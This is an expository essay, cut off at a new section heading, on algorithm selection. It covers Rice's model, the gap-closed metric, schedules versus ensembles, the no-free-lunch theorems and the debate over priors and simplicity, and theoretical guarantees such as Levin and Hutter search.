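# Does general skill at choosing methods beat specialized systems across domains?

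## What is algorithm selection, and what would make it general?

Algorithm selection is the task of choosing which of several available algorithms to run on each problem. It is useful because hard problems seldom have one best method. In propositional satisfiability (SAT), for example, the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Some SAT solvers search systematically through a tree of partial assignments, and others start from a complete guess and repair it step by step. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff explain in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) that tree search suits structured formulas from industry, repair suits randomly generated ones, and either may work well where the other fails. In *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues report similar patterns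 for practically all the hard decision and optimisation problems they survey, and even for sorting. They think researchers are wrong to attribute the pattern to the no-free-lunch theorems, as many do.

A single formula is an instance, the set of available solvers is the portfolio, and the rule that assigns a solver to each instance is the selector. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in the early 1990s and called it meta-learning. Smith-Miles (2008) found that researchers in artificial intelligence and operations research had worked on it separately, using their own terms, and had overlooked how similar their approaches were. In the newest branch, a router reads a prompt and decides which language model should answer it. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues (2026), in *Routeability Before Routing*, treat routing as a case of the older problem but call the analogy incomplete, because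 scores for language models are coarse, many models tie for best on the same prompt, and the result can depend mostly on which models are in the portfolio.

### Rice's model

The field still works with a model that the computer scientist John Rice set out in *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), a 77-page report from Purdue University whose published version dates from 1976. A small invented example contains all its parts. Three solvers take the following times, in seconds, on four instances:

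| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| Solver B | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 55 |
| Solver C | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fastest solver | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The problem space is the set of instances that might arise, here four formulas, and the algorithm space is the portfolio of A, B and C. A performance measure scores each algorithm on each instance, and the table uses seconds, so lower is better. Features are properties of an instance that are quick to compute. A SAT formula is usually written as a list of clauses that must all hold, and a typical feature is the ratio of clauses to variables. The selection map takes the features and returns an algorithm. Suppose the ratio is low for instances 1 and 2 and high for 3 and 4. Then the map "run A if the ratio is low, B if it is high" would pick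 the fastest algorithm for every instance.

Algorithm selection starts with a set of instances I, a set of algorithms, and a measure m(a, i) of how algorithm a performs on instance i, where lower is better. The task is to find a map S from instances to algorithms that minimizes the sum of m(S(i), i) over all i in I. In practice, a selector chooses using only the features f(i) of each instance, so it assigns the same algorithm to any two instances with identical features, even if the algorithms perform differently on them.

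Rice's basic model did not include features. Kotthoff (2012), in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, calls their addition the crucial difference that often makes the approach feasible. A table like the one above is enough to choose an algorithm for instances that someone has already run, but a new formula has no column in the table and can be connected to known results only through its resemblance to old formulas. Rice also allowed for more and less ambitious aims. The most ambitious is to find the best algorithm for every problem. Less ambitious aims are to choose one algorithm for each subclass of problems, to find the best map within a restricted family of maps, or to accept both restrictions. Kotthoff notes that in practice people mostly pursue less than the full aim because they lack data.

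Builders of present-day selectors search a restricted family of maps from problem instances to solvers. They run every solver in the portfolio on a set of training instances, record running times and instance features, and fit a statistical model to the results. Some models predict each solver's time on a new instance, and the selector picks the solver with the lowest predicted time. Others compare the solvers two at a time, and the selector picks the one with the most votes.

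Most of the work goes into the features, whose determination Rice called "one of the most important, yet nebulous, aspects" of the problem. Kerschke and colleagues describe a 2004 collection of 91 SAT features and a 2014 successor with 138. Many of these summarise the formula's structure. Others, called probing features, come from running a solver briefly and recording its progress. Lindauer and colleagues report that some features can take more than half of the total time budget to compute on industrial formulas.

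### Single best, oracle and gap closed

Solver C has the lowest average, 40 seconds. It is the single best, the member of the portfolio that a user would run every time if choosing were impossible. At the other extreme stands the oracle, or virtual best solver, an imaginary selector that picks the fastest solver for each instance in hindsight and pays nothing for doing so. The oracle averages 10 seconds here. The 30 seconds between the two are the most that any selector could gain over C, and the usual yardstick is the share of them that it does gain:

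gap closed = (cost of single best − cost of selector) / (cost of single best − cost of oracle)

A selector as slow as C scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, or 100%. (Competition reports sometimes give the gap remaining, which is 1 minus this score.) A selector that chooses between A and B and is right three times in four averages (10 + 10 + 10 + 100)/4 = 32.5 seconds, which closes 7.5/30 = 25% of the gap. If it is right only half the time, it averages 55 seconds, which is slower than C, and closes −50%. With a share p of correct choices, the average is 10p + 100(1 − p). This equals 40 when p is two thirds, so a selector that is right three times in five is slower than always running C. If reading the features takes 5 seconds per instance, the break-even point rises to about 72%. The selector that is right three times in four then averages 37.5 seconds, which is still faster than C, but it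 has lost two thirds of its advantage.

Counting correct choices can mislead, however. Suppose the selector is almost evenly split on instance 4, and a safety rule sends such cases to C. The average becomes (10 + 10 + 10 + 40)/4 = 17.5 seconds, which closes 75% of the gap, yet the selector still names the fastest solver only three times in four, as before. An error matters in proportion to how much it worsens performance, so Lindauer and colleagues describe each instance as having a weight. *No Panacea in Planning* (2024), on planning routes for many moving agents at once, reports that high accuracy did not guarantee a small distance to the oracle, and that in most cases a small distance required some loss of accuracy. Falling back on the single best does not always help either. Lu and colleagues tried cautious routing of this kind among 66 language models, and it cut losses on three benchmarks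 but increased them on a fourth.

The measure has weaknesses. *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches* (Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues, 2022) discusses a travelling-salesman benchmark on which the single best solver already solved 99.65% of what the oracle solved, which made the formula's denominator tiny. As a result, a selector that solved more than 90% of the instances scored about −19, and it would need nearly twenty perfect scores on other benchmarks to offset that. The score also depends on which data are used to pick the single best solver. The organisers of the 2017 selection competition first used the test instances, then corrected the results by using the training instances, as a user would have to.

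The oracle's score needs the most careful interpretation when outcomes depend on chance, as when a language model answers the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of ten models that each have a 10% chance of answering a question correctly. A router that commits to one model in advance has a 10% chance of being right, whichever it picks. An oracle that gets credit whenever any of the ten is right scores 65%, if the models' errors are independent. That difference is due to luck, so a router could not recover it by choosing better. Even when the gap is not due to luck, a router may be unable to close it, because it has to choose based on the prompt. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) therefore separates the oracle's gain from the best gain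 possible with the information available before answering.

### Choosing and combining

A selector commits to one algorithm, but the same portfolio can be used in other ways, some of which need no features. One is to run A and B side by side and stop when either finishes. On two processors, this takes 10 seconds per instance, the same as the oracle. On one processor that switches between them, it takes about 20 seconds, which closes 67% of the gap. Kerschke and colleagues give the general rule that n algorithms sharing a processor need roughly n times as long as the oracle. To match the 20-second result, a selector would have to be right eight times in nine, even if computing its features took no time.

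A fixed schedule does better still. It runs A for 10 seconds and switches to B if A has not finished. Instances 1 and 2 then take 10 seconds and instances 3 and 4 take 20, and the average of 15 closes 83% of the gap. The example is unusually favorable to a schedule, because A either finishes at exactly 10 seconds or will not finish soon. But Kerschke and colleagues describe fixed schedules as often quite effective and much easier to build than selectors, and leading selection systems begin with one to solve easy instances before computing features.

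Schedules and parallel runs work for SAT because a solver that finishes has settled the question. A model that predicts house prices or answers exam questions always returns something, right or wrong, so running five such models leaves the user with five answers. An ensemble merges them by a vote or an average. This is combining in the full sense, and it can be more accurate than choosing any one model. If one model predicts 8, another predicts 12 and the truth is 10, even the oracle is off by 2, while the average is exactly right. The oracle's performance is therefore an upper limit for every selector over the portfolio, but not for an ensemble of the same models. Chen likewise excludes ensembles from the ceiling on routers that commit to one model, along with cascades, which call a further model after inspecting an earlier answer.

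The drawbacks of an ensemble are that every member runs every time and that poor members affect the result. A system can also select some members and combine only their outputs. *RACER* (2026) describes a router that selects a subset of language models for each query and then aggregates their answers. A larger subset is more likely to contain a model that is right, but it also adds more noise from models that are wrong.

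### Three things that could be general

Everything so far concerns one family of problems and one portfolio. The claim that choosing is a general skill could refer to the trained selection map, the procedure for building such maps, or a single agent's ability to find suitable methods in dissimilar domains. Evidence that one of these is general is only weak evidence that the others are.

A selector is general if someone can train it on SAT formulas and then use it, unchanged, on delivery routes. Its inputs, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, don't exist for delivery routes, and its outputs are SAT solvers, which do not plan routes. *Using Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Algorithm Selection in Constraint Optimisation* (2026) says that hand-made features take a lot of work to design and often cannot generalise across distinct problem domains. A selector could transfer only if both domains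 shared a way of describing instances and a way of describing algorithms. *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (Szeider, 2026) cites work by Stone and colleagues, who wrote travelling-salesman, knapsack and graph-colouring problems in a common form and trained one network to select algorithms for all three. It mostly did about as well as classifiers built on domain-specific features. But that network had training data from all three problems, and a harder test of transfer would be to use it on a fourth problem without training it further.

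A general recipe is a weaker requirement, because each domain gets a new selector and only the procedure that produces it stays the same. Szeider's own system, ZeroFolio, is a clear example. It reads the raw problem file as plain text and uses an off-the-shelf language-processing model to turn the text into a list of numbers. It then finds the ten most similar training instances and picks the algorithm with the best record on them, giving closer neighbours more weight. With the same settings throughout, it closed between 18% and 89% of the gap on eleven benchmarks from seven domains.

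ZeroFolio removes the need to design features, but it still needs run times from every domain where it is used. For one SAT benchmark with 31 solvers and 1,367 instances, collecting them takes more than 42,000 runs, each with a limit of twenty minutes. A method that anyone can apply in any domain also won't necessarily work equally well in all of them. For example, the winner of the 2015 algorithm selection competition had an average rank of 1.4 on SAT but 6.5, out of 8 entries, in the other domains.

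The most ambitious sense of generality is an agent's skill at choosing methods, which is also the closest to what people usually mean by general ability. An agent that takes on tasks in many domains may have no table of past results and no fixed portfolio of algorithms. It has to work out what kind of problem it faces, find candidate methods, try some of them and change its approach when they fail. Rice's map, which takes a problem's features once and returns one algorithm, describes only part of this process.

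Older research on search procedures called hyper-heuristics comes closer to general algorithm selection. A hyper-heuristic solves an optimisation problem by repeatedly choosing among small operations that alter a candidate solution, adjusting its choices as it goes. It receives little more than a broad category for each operation and a score for each resulting solution, so the same program can work on timetables or vehicle routes if someone has written the operations for each.

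Sobotka, Kletzander and colleagues (2025), in *Key Principles in Cross-Domain Hyper-Heuristic Performance*, tested how much the choice of operations contributed to performance. They kept the underlying operations but changed how long the program repeated each one, how strongly each one disturbed the solution and when the program discarded a worse result. Then they let the program choose at random. Random choice from the improved set was competitive with the winner of the field's standard cross-domain competition, and on three real-world problems it outperformed every leading hyper-heuristic they tested. A well-prepared portfolio can therefore produce good results in many domains without any skill in the selector. To show that the selector's skill contributed, an experiment has to hold the portfolio fixed and compare the selector with both random choice and the single best method.

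### The rivals, and what it means to beat them

The alternatives to a selector are a specialized system built for one domain, an ensemble that combines outputs, and a single broadly trained model that is good enough at everything to make choosing unnecessary. The table of run times can illustrate the comparison if instances 1 and 2 belong to one domain and instances 3 and 4 to another. A and B then represent specialized systems, each fast in its own domain and slow in the other, and C represents the broadly trained model.

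C beats both A and B on average over the two domains, but within each domain it is four times slower than the local specialist. The same twelve numbers therefore support both the claim that the generalist beats the specialists and the claim that it loses to them, and many arguments about general systems depend on which comparison the speaker has in mind. A user who knows which domain a problem comes from can run A in one and B in the other, and match the oracle's 10 seconds without a learned selector. In this example, a selector over the same portfolio can at best tie with a collection of clearly labeled specialists. It can win only where the labels are missing, or where instances within one domain differ so much that no specialist suits them all. C may also improve, and if it took 20 seconds instead of 40, a selector between A and B would have to be right eight times in nine to match it.

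Which system wins on average depends on how performance is scored. Amadini and colleagues compared six selection systems on fifteen benchmarks. Measured by gap closed, ASAP came first and a plain random forest (a vote among many decision trees) came last. Under another reasonable score, which awards points for each rival beaten on each instance, the random forest came first and ASAP came last. The random forest was faster than ASAP on 11,983 instances and slower on only 3,618, but ASAP solved more instances overall, and the forest's lead came largely from easy ones.

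Time limits can have the same effect. Competitions commonly count a run that hits the limit as ten times the limit. If the limit in the example were 50 seconds, each wrong choice between A and B would count as 500 seconds, and the selector that is right three times in four would average 132.5 seconds and lose badly to C. Averaging the formula over instances, instead of applying it once to the totals, also changes the figures. *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (2026) reports one selector that closed 48% of the gap when the formula was applied to the totals, and 76% when it was averaged over the instances where the single best and the oracle differed.

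The remaining condition concerns computing time, and it is the easiest to leave out. Computing features takes time, collecting training data takes far more, and an ensemble of ten models has to run all ten. Even for the simplest arrangement in the example, the advantage depends on how time is measured. Running A and B side by side on two processors takes 10 seconds, which is four times as fast as C's 40 seconds. But it uses 20 seconds of processor time to C's 40, so by that measure it is only twice as good.

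## Do the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general selector?

In the example of the three solvers, a selector could beat every member of its portfolio because the ratio of clauses to variables predicted which solver would be fast. The no-free-lunch theorems show that such an advantage disappears when averaged over every way the instances could have turned out. Over all possible problems, every method of learning or searching performs equally well, and so does every method of choosing among methods. This is also true of specialized systems, so the theorems don't show that each domain needs its own, although people often cite them as a reason. They do rule out a selector that works without any assumptions about its problems.

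### The theorem for learning

David Wolpert published the theorem for supervised learning, the task of predicting labels for new inputs from labeled examples, in 1996. (Schaffer had published a similar result in 1994 under the name of a conservation law.) The smallest interesting case has three inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1. A learner sees that the first input has label 1 and must predict the labels of the other two. Four completions are possible, and the table gives the share of correct predictions for three learners:

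| True labels of the unseen inputs | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that predicts 1, 1 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Learner that predicts 0, 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Learner that predicts 1, 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The only other option, predicting 0, 1, also averages 50%. Every learner gets both unseen labels right on one completion, one right on two completions, and neither right on the last. The label of the first input doesn't help, because it fits all four completions equally well, and half of them have a 1 at each unseen input.

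Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an exact general statement for two labels. The inputs come from a finite or countable set, with any distribution. Each input x has its own probability p(x) of carrying the label 1, and these probabilities are random: independent of each other and uniform between 0 and 1. A learning algorithm A receives a sample S of n labeled inputs and returns a rule A(S) for predicting labels. Then for every A and every n that leaves some inputs unseen,

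expected error of A(S) on inputs outside S = 1/2

where the expectation runs over the label probabilities and over the samples. The restriction to inputs outside S is essential, since a learner that memorizes its examples will obviously do better on those than one that ignores them. The way of counting errors matters too. As Wolpert explains in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), the result requires a "homogeneous" loss function, meaning roughly that no guess is safer than another when all labels are equally likely. Counting right and wrong answers meets this condition. Squared error does not, because a guess in the middle of the range is then safer than a guess at either end.

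### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search. Here a function assigns a value to each point of a finite space, and an algorithm looks for a good value by evaluating one new point at a time. It learns nothing about the function except the values it has found so far, and it uses these to pick the next point. Take any two algorithms a and b, any number of evaluations m, any score k, and any performance measure that depends only on the sequence of values found. Then, counting over all possible functions,

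number of functions on which a scores k after m evaluations = number of functions on which b scores k after m evaluations

There are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points. Suppose the aim is to find a 1. Whatever order an algorithm follows, even if it adapts that order to the values it finds, it succeeds at the first evaluation on four functions, at the second on two and at the third on one. It never succeeds on the function that is 0 everywhere. The general proof extends this reasoning one evaluation at a time. Whatever values an algorithm has found, the functions that still fit them divide evenly over the possible values at the next point, whichever point that is. Past values therefore don't help predict future ones. As a result, an algorithm that always moves uphill is no better at finding a maximum, averaged over all functions, than one that always moves downhill.

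The no-free-lunch theorem for search does not apply to SAT solvers that search through a tree of partial assignments. The theorem counts evaluations and ignores running time, but these solvers are usually judged by their running time. They also read the formula itself, and Wolpert and Macready exclude techniques such as branch and bound, which evaluate partial solutions. This supports the view of Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues that researchers are wrong to use the no-free-lunch theorems to explain why such solvers have different strengths.

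### Why a selector is not exempt

The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to a selector that chooses a method for each problem, so having a winning method available for every problem does not by itself give the selector an advantage. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, imagines two scientists with the same collection of learning algorithms. One chooses by cross-validation. She holds back part of her data, trains each algorithm on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back part. The other uses anti-cross-validation, which runs the same test but keeps the worst algorithm. Because the collection is fixed, each scientist's whole procedure is a rule that turns data into predictions. That makes each procedure a learning algorithm, so the theorem covers both and they tie.

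A small example shows where each of them does better. Suppose three labels arrive in order, and the portfolio has two members. "Repeat" predicts that the next label will equal the last one, and "switch" predicts that it will differ. The selector checks which member would have correctly predicted the second label from the first, then uses that member to predict the third.

| Sequence | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
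|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member chosen | repeat | repeat | switch | switch | switch | switch | repeat | repeat |
| Third label predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right |

Choosing the better member gives the right answer on 000, 010, 101 and 111, the sequences in which the rule that has worked keeps working. Choosing the worse member gives the right answer on the other four, in which that rule fails when the selector relies on it. The theorem weights both kinds of sequence equally. Nearly everyone who works with data expects more of the first kind. Wolpert remarks that nobody debates this expectation, although it is very hard to express mathematically.

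The same reasoning applies to selectors that learn from a record of past runs. In another of Wolpert's examples, Professors Smith and Jones each design a search algorithm for every problem they receive, and the data show which of them did better on each past problem. This is Rice's selection problem with a portfolio of two. Averaged over all the ways new problems could turn out, betting on the professor with the better record works as well as betting on the one with the worse record. A table of SAT running times therefore guarantees nothing about the next formula unless one assumes that new formulas resemble old ones in the features that matter.

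A selector that judges algorithms by trial runs needs assumptions about the algorithms as well as the problems. Wolpert and Macready also considered a single fixed function and averaged over algorithms. In their setup, two algorithms each run for a while, and a "choosing procedure" then decides which one continues. Averaged over all pairs of algorithms, continuing with the one that has found the better value does no better than continuing with the other, because most conceivable algorithms behave erratically and their early results do not predict their later ones. Such a selector therefore needs a portfolio of algorithms that behave consistently enough for a trial to be informative. Deliberately designed algorithms usually meet that condition without their designers having to think about it.

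### How often the premise holds

The theorems' obvious weakness is that they average over all possible problems. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that search algorithms also tie on a smaller set of functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. With three points, the functions 100, 010 and 001 form a closed set, and every algorithm needs two evaluations on average to find the 1. Without 001, the set is no longer closed. An algorithm that tries the first two points before the third then needs 1.5 evaluations on average, while one that starts with the third needs 2.5.

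Closed sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* gives a formula for counting them. With three points and two values, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions are closed, or about 6%. With eight points and two values, 511 of roughly 10^77 sets are closed, or about 4 × 10^-75 of the total. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* extends the condition to functions with unequal probabilities. A tie then requires any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other to have the same probability. A distribution picked at random has no chance of meeting this requirement exactly.

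The count alone is weak evidence. It treats every set of functions as equally likely, the same kind of assumption that makes the original theorem look artificial, and the rare closed sets could in principle be the ones that matter. Igel and Toussaint raise this possibility and give a better argument against it. In practical search spaces, some points are usually neighbors, and neighbors have similar values. For example, if two stops on a delivery route trade places, the shortest possible route does not normally become the longest. A set with a limit on how much neighbors' values can differ is not closed, because a closed set must include the shuffled functions that put the highest value next to the lowest. A cap on the number of local minima (points that are better than all their neighbors) breaks closure in the same way.

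Breaking closure means that algorithms can differ in average performance, but it doesn't show which is better or by how much. In a large space, removing one non-constant function from the set of all functions breaks closure but barely changes any algorithm's average. Igel and Toussaint therefore speak of a "free appetizer". *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) reports that for functions of a real-valued input, algorithms tie only in a few extreme cases. This result is of limited help in practice because computers represent each number with 32 or 64 bits, which makes every search space finite.

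### Wolpert's answer about priors

Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely, and he objects to readers who think the theorems depend on that claim. His reply is about priors, which give each possible problem a probability. The uniform prior gives them all the same one. In the example with three labels, cross-validation's accuracy is the total probability of the four sequences it gets right. Suppose a prior gives those four a total of 70%. Swapping the probabilities within each pair of sequences that differ only in their last label, such as 000 and 001, gives a mirror-image prior under which cross-validation is right 30% of the time and its opposite is right 70% of the time. Every prior has such a mirror image, so in this sense as many priors favor one method as the other.

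Wolpert proves the general version by averaging over all priors. By symmetry, every possible problem is equally probable in that average, so all methods tie, as they do in the uniform case. Someone who knows only that the real world is not uniform therefore has no reason yet to prefer any method. Wolpert and Macready point out that structure in a class of problems justifies an algorithm only if the designer knows the structure and builds it into the algorithm.

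Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this argument only repeats the difficulty at the level of priors. Concluding anything from the number of priors on each side requires giving all priors equal weight, which needs as much justification as giving equal weight to all problems. They also object to Wolpert placing the burden of proof on whoever prefers a method. Citing earlier work by Rao and colleagues, they point out that a uniform prior describes a universe in which learning is impossible, because each unseen label remains a coin flip however many examples one has seen.

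Experience counts heavily against such a universe. If labels were coin flips, a prediction rule fixed in advance would have less than a 10^-200 chance of making 50 or fewer errors on 1,000 new cases, and machine-learning systems achieve error rates like that every day. This does not refute Wolpert's mathematics, because no amount of past data can exclude a world that has been orderly in every case observed so far and is random in all the rest. This is David Hume's problem of induction, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that the theorems lead back to it without making it any worse. The problem affects a SAT solver's designer, a doctor and a general selector equally. Wolpert wrote in 1996 that he was not claiming all algorithms are equivalent in practice. The two sides disagree about what one can justify before any experience, which has little bearing on whether a general selector would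 work.

### The argument from simplicity

A general selector needs problems from different domains to share similar kinds of order, or assumptions that help in one domain will be useless in another. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that they do. They measure order by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the string itself. At most one string in 512 can be compressed by ten bits or more, so an average over all possible datasets is almost entirely an average over random noise. Goldblum and colleagues use this measure to prove a no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random and the dataset is large enough, then with high probability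 no model of limited size predicts the labels appreciably better than chance.

Real datasets look very different from randomly labeled ones. Any model that predicts labels better than chance can also be used to compress them, since one can store the model and then use only a few bits for each label it considers highly probable. Goldblum and colleagues did this with small neural networks on a range of tabular datasets and with image networks on two standard image datasets. For most of these datasets, the network and the compressed labels together took up far less space than the uncompressed labels, which rules out random labeling with very high confidence.

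The other half of the argument is that neural networks favor simple patterns even outside the domains they were designed for. Image networks have a strong built-in assumption that neighboring pixels are related. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data about topics such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small image network on the result. The network still predicted well on new rows, even though neighboring pixels were now unrelated. A mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy. They found a similar preference for simplicity in the language models of the time. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that required longer formulas, and even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights tended to produce repetitive sequences.

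These findings undermine the claim that each domain must have its own learning method, but they give much less support to the claim that a general method beats specialized ones. The experiment with tables compared the image network with chance and a theoretical bound, but the relevant comparison was with the best method designed for tables. A shared preference for simplicity is also a loose requirement. A decision tree and a straight-line fit both meet it, but different patterns are simple for each, and which predicts better depends on the data. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot carry out many simple algorithms, because they do a limited amount of computation for each input.

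Streeter made a similar argument earlier, showing in 2003 that no-free-lunch results fail for sets of functions with sufficiently short descriptions. Wolpert responded to one argument of this type that it assumes a prior in favor of short programs, and that some algorithms will unsurprisingly do better under that prior. He is right, but whether real data are compressible is an empirical question that his objection doesn't address. The datasets that Goldblum and colleagues tested were compressible.

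Goldblum and colleagues also apply the argument directly to selection. Suppose someone chooses among 100 million models by their accuracy on 20,000 held-back examples. Even with so many candidates, there is a probability above 99% that the winner's error on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Choosing from a huge portfolio is therefore statistically safe, provided that new examples come from the same source as the held-back ones. Training 100 million models can still be too expensive, and Goldblum and colleagues call the procedure impractical. The guarantee also covers only one dataset at a time, so a new domain would require new examples and a new choice.

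They add that a single learner can sometimes make the choice unnecessary. A small image network did better than a large one on small datasets and worse on a large dataset. A weighted mixture of the two networks, with a penalty for relying on the large network, did well on both sizes of dataset.

### General rules and local assumptions

If every method needs assumptions, it matters where a selector's assumptions come from. Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish methods that take only data from methods that also take a model, which expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. Cross-validation is the second kind, because the user must supply a list of candidates. The no-free-lunch theorems apply to cross-validation with a particular list, but the procedure itself favors no list, and one can ask whether it makes good use of whatever list it is given.

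It does. Consider the simplest version, which trains m candidates on one half of n examples and keeps the candidate with the fewest errors on the other half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that

expected error of the chosen candidate ≤ expected error of the best candidate + √(ln m / n)

With 10,000 examples, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points for ten candidates and about 3.7 for a million. The bound holds for any labels, as long as the examples are independent draws from one source. The reverse bound applies to anti-cross-validation, so it ends up close to the worst candidate.

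This is consistent with the tie between the two procedures, because when labels are random, the best and the worst candidates both have an error of about 50%, and it makes no difference which of them a procedure finds. Cross-validation has an advantage exactly when the portfolio contains something worth choosing. Wolpert objects that guarantees of this sort count errors on inputs that the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that such inputs are usually too rare to matter. With 40 yes-or-no features, evenly distributed inputs and fewer than a million examples, they change the expected error by less than about one in a million. Wolpert also objects that the guarantee averages over datasets, while a user has only one. Under a uniform prior, a low error on held-back data would indeed be a fluke with no implications for new cases, but this only matters to someone who takes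 that prior seriously after seeing the data.

A recipe for building selectors can be fully general, because it gets its assumptions from each new portfolio and set of features. A trained selector already contains particular assumptions and will fail where they are false. Sterkenburg and Grünwald limit the theorems to methods that draw conclusions from data alone, which would exclude an agent that also reads a description of its task. But if the description were treated as part of the data, all methods would tie again when averaged over every possible pairing of descriptions with tasks. A description is useful only because people tend to describe similar tasks in similar words.

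The separation between rule and assumptions is less clear for deep learning, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so the choice of network reveals little about what the user expects. Most of the preference for some functions over others comes from the training procedure, in ways that researchers only partly understand. Also, theory can show that a method works well relative to a chosen set of hypotheses, but it cannot give an absolute justification for any such set, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) concludes in its discussion of simplicity.

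### What the theorems leave to evidence

Wolpert and Macready express their result as a formula that applies to every method, general or specialized. A method's expected performance is its average performance across all possible problems, weighted by how likely each problem is. A method therefore does well to the extent that it is good at the likely problems. They call this alignment. They suggest that years of research on the travelling-salesman problem have produced algorithms aligned with the versions of it that interest researchers.

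The formula shows why the theorems do not favor specialized systems. A method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others, but those don't have to be problems anyone wants to solve. One method could do well on SAT formulas, delivery routes and house prices, and do worse than average on an immense number of random functions. The theorems neither require nor rule out a trade-off between two real domains. Whether one exists depends on how much the domains have in common.

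Two methods with the same average performance can also differ in risk. One may beat the other by a wide margin on a few problems and lose by a little on many, and Schurz's attempt to justify induction rests on comparisons of this kind. In some formal settings, methods are not even tied. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by Belot on predicting endless sequences of zeros and ones with computable methods. For every method in these settings, there is a broader one that succeeds wherever the first does and in further cases, although no method succeeds everywhere. Only tests on real problems can show whether this happens in practice. For a selector, the main assumption to test is that algorithms that did well on earlier instances will also do well on new ones with similar features, first within a single domain and then across several.

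## What can be guaranteed about a system that learns to choose?

The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a guarantee that a selector will do well on any problem it is given. They allow guarantees relative to the selector's own portfolio, such as a limit on how much slower it can be than the best method in the portfolio. Some of these guarantees assume almost nothing about the problems, but they either take a lot of computing time to achieve or compare the selector with a weak baseline. Those that take less computing time assume that new instances come from the same source as old ones, which is not true of a new domain.

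### Running everything

If k solvers take equal turns, they need at most about k times as long as the oracle. This guarantee requires no training data and no assumption that new instances resemble old ones, so it holds in every domain where at least one solver works and a finished run settles the question.

Taking equal turns can lose more time to the factor k than it saves. In *Combining Multiple Heuristics Online*, Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007) calculated how equal turns would have performed in a 2006 competition for planning programs. Together, the planners would have solved 89 problems, with an average of 1,244 seconds of processor time. SATPLAN, the fastest single planner, solved 83 with an average of 507 seconds. In cross-validation, a schedule with unequal turns, fitted to records of when each planner finishes, solved 97 problems and averaged 407 seconds.

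In 1973 Leonid Levin extended the idea of taking turns to all possible programs. Infinitely many programs cannot have equal turns, so Levin's search gives a program p that is l(p) bits long a share of 2^−l(p) of the computing time. It stops when some program produces an answer that passes a check. If p solves the instance, then

time of Levin search ≤ 2^l(p) × (running time of p + time to check its answer)

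This holds for every program, including those that nobody has written yet. The factor 2^l(p) does not grow with the size of the instance, so Levin's search is as fast as the best program by the usual standard of theoretical computer science, which ignores constant factors. In practice, the factor can make the search far too slow to use. The search could take almost 13 days to reach and run a 40-bit program, the length of five typed characters, that needs only a millionth of a second by itself. For a program of 1,000 bits, the factor is about 10^301.

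Levin's search also needs answers that are quick to check, which excludes many problems. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced the check on each answer with a proof about the program. His algorithm starts from a formal specification of the problem. It spends a tenth of its time listing all possible proofs, in search of ones that establish that some program p meets the specification within some time limit t_p. It spends another tenth calculating these limits for the instance x that it has to solve. The remaining 80% goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest limit. For every program p with a provable limit,

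time of Hutter's algorithm ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

On large enough instances, the algorithm is therefore often only about five times slower than the best provable limit, even if nobody knows the program that achieves it. But the constant d_p grows exponentially with the length of the program and its time limit, and c_p, which accounts for the search through proofs, grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the power of two in Hutter's formula for c_p exceeds 10^301. He calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous", but they are upper limits, and he mentions that researchers have used versions of Levin's search on some difficult learning problems. He adds that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. Predicting house prices is one, because no formal specification defines the right answer.

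A fully general way of choosing algorithms therefore exists in theory. Trying every program makes it general but also useless in practice. To do better, a selector has to learn from experience which programs tend to work.

### Learning from a sample of instances

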